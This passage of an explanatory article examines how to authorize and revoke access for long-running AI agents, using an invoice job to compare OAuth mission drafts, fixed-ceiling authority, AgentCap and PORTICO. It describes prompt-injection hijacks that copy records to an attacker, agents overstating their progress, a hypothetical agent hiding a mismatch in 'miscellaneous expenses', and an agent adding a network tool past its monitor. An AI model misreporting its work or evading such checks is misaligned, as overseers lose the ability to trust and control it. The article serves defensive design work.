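An agent may also need to pause without ending its mission. McGuinness's core draft doesn't define a state for a mission waiting for human approval, or a way to hold and resume the agent's access. It leaves both to later work. Hardt deliberately left out a suspended state. The person server cannot notify the agent that a mission has resumed, so the agent would have to keep checking, perhaps for days. For a long pause, Hardt would rather end the mission and start another.

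This is awkward for a missed check-in, where read-only access is often better than stopping the job. The company could instead keep the mission active and have the server issue only read-only tokens until the accountant answers. McGuinness's rules seem to permit this, since any token can carry fewer permissions than the mission allows. The company would have to build the check-in itself.

McGuinness has put several missing features into optional companion drafts:

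| Companion draft | What it would add to the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Mission Status | Ways to suspend, resume and complete the mission |
| Mission Lifecycle Signals | Messages that tell other systems when the mission changes |
| Mission Expansion | A newly approved mission that follows on from the first, with wider permissions |
| Mission-Bound Runtime Enforcement | A check on each important action just before it happens |
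| Mission Consumption Metering | Limits on spending, number of calls or hours of activity |
| Mission Consent Evidence | A record of what the accountant saw before approving |
| Mission Cross-Domain Projection | A way for another organization's server to honour the mission |

An unattended job that changes accounts probably needs the first and fourth of these. McGuinness considers the core draft sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions, and wants the check on each action added for anything more consequential. Without that check, an agent that follows a planted instruction can misuse everything its mission allows, though it can't enlarge the mission.

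### McGuinness's case against the design

McGuinness has also argued the other side, and the objections are worth taking seriously.

One concern is that the authorization server becomes too important. It would decide which jobs may continue, but the identity team that runs it often doesn't know when a manager has cancelled a piece of work. An attacker who took over the server could also keep a cancelled job running. If companies shortened token lifetimes to make revocation faster, outages would interrupt more agents. A ten-minute outage would interrupt every agent that depended on five-minute tokens, compared with about one in six agents using one-hour tokens that they replaced only at expiry.

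McGuinness's alternative is a separate mission service, which the people who manage the work could run. Authorization servers, job schedulers and workflow software would query it to check whether a mission was still active. I think this fits the Saturday example better, because the scheduler could stop queued entries as well as tokens. But it would add another service that has to be available at every renewal, and somebody would still have to report the cancellation.

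Another objection is that translating a task into permissions is the hard part. "Reconcile the quarter's invoices" might mean only comparing two lists, or it might include reading contracts and emailing suppliers, so two servers could produce different permissions from the same description. The draft partly addresses this by letting the agent propose specific permissions, which the server may only narrow. The same proposal under the same version of the company's rules must then produce the same result. However, the accountant still has to understand the list of permissions, even at 17:00 on a Friday.

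Agents also change their plans. Suppose the invoice agent needs an invoice dated 29 June to explain a July payment. Its mission only covers records from 1 July, so it has to leave the payment unresolved or ask for a wider mission in the middle of the night. After a few weekends like this, the team may start requesting access to the whole ledger every time, and the mission would then limit very little. McGuinness suggests setting limits for the whole task, such as a maximum amount or a particular customer, instead of listing every record the agent may need. That helps, but someone still has to choose the limits before the work begins. This seems to me the most serious objection for unattended jobs.

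A more cautious option is to give agents almost no lasting permission and have a person approve each step. That could suit an agent that pays suppliers. For the invoice job, it would bring back the long waits and the approvals from tired reviewers that make frequent check-ins unattractive.

McGuinness concludes that missions are the right idea but may belong in OAuth only temporarily. The simplest and most useful part of a mission is the record of whether the task is still active, which would have been enough to stop the agent on Saturday morning.

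### What exists so far

Hardt's IETF draft lists four implementations of AAuth, all described as exploratory: a TypeScript package from Hardt's company, Hellō; a .NET toolkit; a Python demonstration; and an extension for Keycloak, an open-source login server. None of the descriptions mentions missions. McGuinness's draft lists no implementations. Neither author reports a trial on a job that lasts for days, so it is unknown how often missions would wrongly stop an agent or fail to stop one that should stop.

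A company could build the basic check without waiting for either proposal if its authorization server lets developers add their own rule at refresh. The company would give each job a status and an end date, and the server would look them up before issuing another access token. With one-hour tokens, the invoice agent would lose access by 11:00 on Saturday, an hour after the finance director called off the job. This check would not give the accountant McGuinness's detailed permissions or give an auditor the fingerprints.

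## Can an agent's progress or conduct justify more time?

A mission check stops the invoice agent if someone cancels the reconciliation, but not if the agent has been stuck in a loop since Friday night or is following instructions hidden in an invoice, because the company still wants the task done. Several proposals from 2026 therefore use evidence about the agent itself, such as whether it is still running, how much it has done and how it has behaved.

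### Evidence from the agent under review

The agent often produces this evidence itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that the session that would gain extra access may also generate the test results, error rates and work history used to justify it. The paper also separates competence from resistance to attack. Matching 2,000 invoices correctly doesn't show that an agent would ignore a line in the next invoice telling it to send the ledger to a stranger.

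Even an honest agent can misjudge its own progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had models help simulated telecom customers and label the stage of the task in each message, then compared the labels with the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but less than 12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong answers in the middle named a stage they had already passed. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle, once the researchers had removed extra formatting from its replies, but only 48% of the time after the task was complete. If renewal depended on such reports, an agent could lose access in the middle of good work or keep it after finishing.

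Coding agents also exaggerate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated success, though this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, even though it had sent its changes to the wrong place. Wang and colleagues recommend checking an agent's progress reports against an independent record wherever one exists.

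### A limit that good work cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang call their solution, published in July 2026, "earned authority under a fixed ceiling". When the accountant approves the job, the approval fixes three things:

- a ceiling, which is the most the agent can ever do under this approval;
- the agent's starting permissions, which may be lower;
- a list of changes to the agent or the task that the approval can survive.

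A monitor outside the agent's control then applies one rule:

permissions in force = permissions proposed ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means "whatever appears in both". Suppose the ceiling lets the agent post entries of up to €10,000, but the agent starts with a limit of €1,000. If the evidence on Saturday is good, the monitor can raise the limit to €10,000. A proposal to raise it to €50,000 would still result in a limit of €10,000. The monitor can remove permissions at any time without evidence, but it needs evidence to add one or swap one for another.

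The model counts actions rather than hours, but Zhang and Zhang note that a system could add a deadline. The ceiling would then include an absolute expiry that evidence of good work could not extend.

According to Zhang and Zhang, industry guidance often recommends giving agents more autonomy after good performance. Suppose each successful day raised the agent's posting limit by €10,000, with no maximum. A hijacked agent could work well for as long as necessary and then post a huge false entry, so the company could learn little about its real risk from the agent's limit on any given day. With a fixed ceiling, an agent that completely fools the monitor still gets no more than the accountant accepted on Friday.

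The €1,000 starting limit is therefore also weak protection against an attacker. If the agent can produce the evidence needed to raise it, the company has to plan for losses at the €10,000 limit. The lower limit still reduces the harm from honest mistakes. It is a real security barrier only if at least one condition for raising it is something the agent cannot bring about, such as a person's signature, a test run by an independent evaluator or a set date.

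Permissions also tend to rise to the maximum and stay there, because past successes remain on the record. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This limits an honest agent's access, but a hijacked agent could earn the permission back the same way as before.

### When an approval survives a change

The list of permitted changes covers a different risk, which is that the agent working on Sunday may not be the one the accountant approved on Friday. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change:

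| What changes | Example in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or memory | The company switches to another model on Saturday |
| Its tools | An update adds a tool that can reach the internet |
| Its helpers | The agent starts a new subagent to check tax |
| The stage of the task | The agent moves from matching invoices to posting entries |
| The information it relies on | It saves text from an invoice as a lasting rule |
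| The controls around it | Someone turns off logging |

If a change is not on the approved list, the monitor suspends the approval, even if the agent's permissions are still below the ceiling. The accountant could put routine software updates on the list so that they don't interrupt the job. The fourth row is easy to overlook because the program, model and tools all stay the same.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its actions beyond the ceiling, as long as the monitor controls every protected action and correctly identifies what each one can do. These conditions are demanding. In their counterexample, a monitor classifies an agent as able only to run tests on its own machine. The agent's software then adds a network tool without notifying the monitor, which keeps approving the "local" test even though it now sends its output to an outside server.

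The proof also doesn't cover whether a permitted action is sensible or whether the agent combines two permitted actions to leak a secret. Zhang and Zhang have not built the system or measured how often harmless changes would interrupt work.

### Evidence that no longer fits

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026), Shajari asks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and up to date, and whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on invoices in euros in June, and on Saturday the agent reaches a batch in yen. The test results are still valid, but they provide little evidence of how well the agent handles currency conversion.

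The system uses evidence in four steps:

1. It keeps only the evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions.
2. It uses that evidence to support claims, such as "this agent posts entries reliably".
3. The company's policy turns the claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set in advance.
4. If the permissions change, a version number called the authority epoch goes up by one. The system rejects any action approved under an older number.

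If the agent's permissions shrink while entries are still waiting for the midnight batch, the last step could stop those entries, provided the accounting system checks the number just before posting.

Shajari built a prototype in which an agent trades through a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved from normal conditions to conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. Nothing about the agent changed, but its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost permission to trade live, and a person had to approve its proposals. The agent regained its permissions when the market returned to normal. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not affect them, as intended. In another test, the system blocked an order that it had approved before the agent's permissions were reduced, and the broker never received it.

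Evidence alone doesn't determine the right level of access. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

The 48 trading tests show that the software follows its own rules. They do not compare it with any other authorization system, and Shajari designed both the system and the tests. They also show permissions shrinking and recovering, but not an agent gaining more permissions than it started with, which renewal for good conduct would require. No test used evidence about the agent's behaviour. Shajari also warns of a new kind of attack, in which someone triggers false alarms to keep cutting the agent's permissions. This could stall the invoice job all weekend.

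### A token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), also from November, checks every tool call before it happens. If the call passes, the agent gets a token for one action on one resource, with a short lifetime and a call budget (the number of times it can use the token). In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. As a prerequisite, the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The payee's details must also come from a trusted source, not only from a document the agent has read.

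In the invoice job, a worker might have to read the invoice and its payments before it could get a token to post one correction. A thief who stole that token could post at most one entry. But the budget applies to each token separately, so an agent that keeps passing the checks can keep getting new ones. The budget therefore doesn't limit the length of the job, whereas a cap on the mission's tokens can.

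AgentCap also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. A refused request or a suspicious result cuts the score by 30%, while a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three of these cuts in a row lower the starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second cut and all access after the third.

Sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single bad result blocks it. The agent would then need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8:

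1 − 0.44 × 0.99^79 ≈ 0.80

If reading an invoice counted as a normal result, a hijacked invoice agent could regain its permission to post by reading 79 invoices. The score is useful for stopping an agent that repeatedly does suspicious things, but the agent largely controls the evidence, which is the weakness Zhang and Zhang identified. AgentCap's other checks would still apply to each entry.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The researchers ran the same models with and without AgentCap:

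| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

They also compared AgentCap on AgentDojo with Progent, a system in which a model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed fewer user tasks under attack (59.6%, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap) and let more attacks through.

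In one smaller test, a baseline with only a time limit and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. In the same scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and still completed the intended work. Short expiry and call budgets limit how much an attacker can do, but they do not distinguish malicious calls from legitimate ones.

These are strong results against planted instructions, but AgentCap also reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. The researchers ran each test once and wrote the policies by hand. Some attacks still succeeded because a policy did not protect a particular field. Neither benchmark tests a job that lasts days, so the results do not show how often a false alarm would stop an honest agent over a weekend.

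### Withdrawing permission when a step ends

An agent can also keep a permission after the reason for it has gone. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight production agents and, on three systems, demonstrates the reuse of permission that users had given in an earlier context. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, proposes a remedy for coding agents called PORTICO:

1. A written contract lists the files the agent can use from the start and others it may request.
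2. When the agent needs another file, it asks PORTICO and receives a temporary permission.
3. The agent edits the file.
4. PORTICO runs a test. If the test passes, PORTICO withdraws the permission.
5. The agent cannot use the file again without a new grant.

To decide whether a step is finished, PORTICO relies on tests that PORTICO itself launched, on the software that manages the workflow or on a person's decision, rather than on the agent's own statement. The invoice agent could likewise get permission to correct one supplier's account and lose that permission once a separate check confirmed the balance.

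The main comparison was between PORTICO and a version that gave the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after the step had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them. PORTICO also refused all six scripted attempts to write to a file, and the other version allowed those too. These results were almost inevitable, since withdrawal was the only difference between the versions. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they do not show how often agents misuse old permissions.

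The more informative result is that PORTICO completed fewer tasks. In 185 runs on tasks that needed extra files, it completed 161, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. In another 42 tests, it completed 31, while the version that never withdrew permission completed all 42. Sometimes PORTICO closed access too early, and the agent either did not ask for it again or had no way to. A developer at a desk could restore access quickly, but the invoice agent might have to wait until Monday for someone to do it.

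Santos-Grueiro has released PORTICO's code, including a server that works with MCP, and AgentCap wraps MCP tools. Both are working research software, like Shajari's prototype, but none of the three papers reports use in a real business.

### Three ways to decide on another hour

Suppose the authorization server renews the invoice agent's one-hour access token only if the agent passes a test. The simplest test is a liveness signal, a regular message showing that the program is still running. Version 0.1 of *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a standard for these messages. Each agent declares how often it will send one, and a status server marks the agent as unreachable if the messages stop. The proposal covers status reports, not credentials, but an authorization server could use the status when deciding whether to renew the token.

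If someone copied an agent's refresh token, a liveness test would stop the copy from working once the agent finished and stopped sending messages, unless the thief could fake the messages too. But Gosmar and colleagues warn that a stuck agent looks like a slow one, and that a hijacked agent keeps communicating normally. Their server can therefore also mark an agent as stalled, and a status set by an operator or a safety system overrides the agent's own.

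The server could instead ask the agent how many invoices it has matched. That takes little work, but it relies on the reports that Wang and colleagues found unreliable.

The third option is a separate program with its own read-only access to the accounting system. Every hour, it calculates what the company owes each supplier from the invoices and payments, which the agent cannot change. It then compares the result with the ledger and counts how many more suppliers now match. If three hours pass without a new match, the server stops the agent from posting but lets it keep reading.

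The agent could cheat by posting whatever amount makes a supplier's total match and charging the difference to "miscellaneous expenses", so the program also has to check that each correction refers to a real invoice or payment and uses a suitable account.

Three hypothetical agents run under the 80-hour authorization, which ends at 01:00 on Tuesday. One gets stuck in a loop at 22:00 on Friday. Another reads a planted instruction at 02:00 on Saturday and starts copying the company's records to an attacker while still reconciling invoices. The third works as intended but needs five hours for one difficult supplier's account, which occupies all its workers.

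| Agent | Liveness signal | Agent's own report | Separately checked totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Full access for another 75 hours | Up to 75 hours, if it keeps reporting progress | Posting stops after 3 hours |
| Hijacked | Full access for another 71 hours | Another 71 hours, if its reports look normal | Another 71 hours, if its accounting work stays good |
| Slow but honest | Full access throughout | Full access, if its reports are accurate | Posting stops after 3 hours and returns about 2 hours later |

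Checked totals are the best of the three tests for catching a stuck agent. The company should also alert the accountant when the agent's posting access ends, and set a later time for its reading access to end. None of the tests catches a hijacked agent that keeps doing its job well. Limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data are more useful against that.

The slow agent needs a way to get its posting permission back. With read-only access, it can't post the corrections that would make the supplier's total match, so it could fail every later test. It should be able to submit draft corrections instead. If the separate program finds that the drafts are properly supported and would make the totals match, the server can restore permission to post.

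Checked progress could also justify a longer authorization. If the job ran 20% slower than expected, it would take 86.4 hours and finish at 07:24 on Tuesday, more than six hours after the authorization ended. On Friday, the accountant could instead approve up to 104 hours, until 01:00 on Wednesday, and make each renewal depend on the separate check. The slow agent would have time to finish, and the stuck one would still not be allowed to post after 01:00 on Saturday.

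The longer ceiling would also give the hijacked agent an extra day. The accountant returns at 09:00 on Monday and can extend the job then if it is running late, so the 80-hour limit is the better choice. The longer ceiling would make more sense over a holiday, when nobody will be back before the authorization ends.
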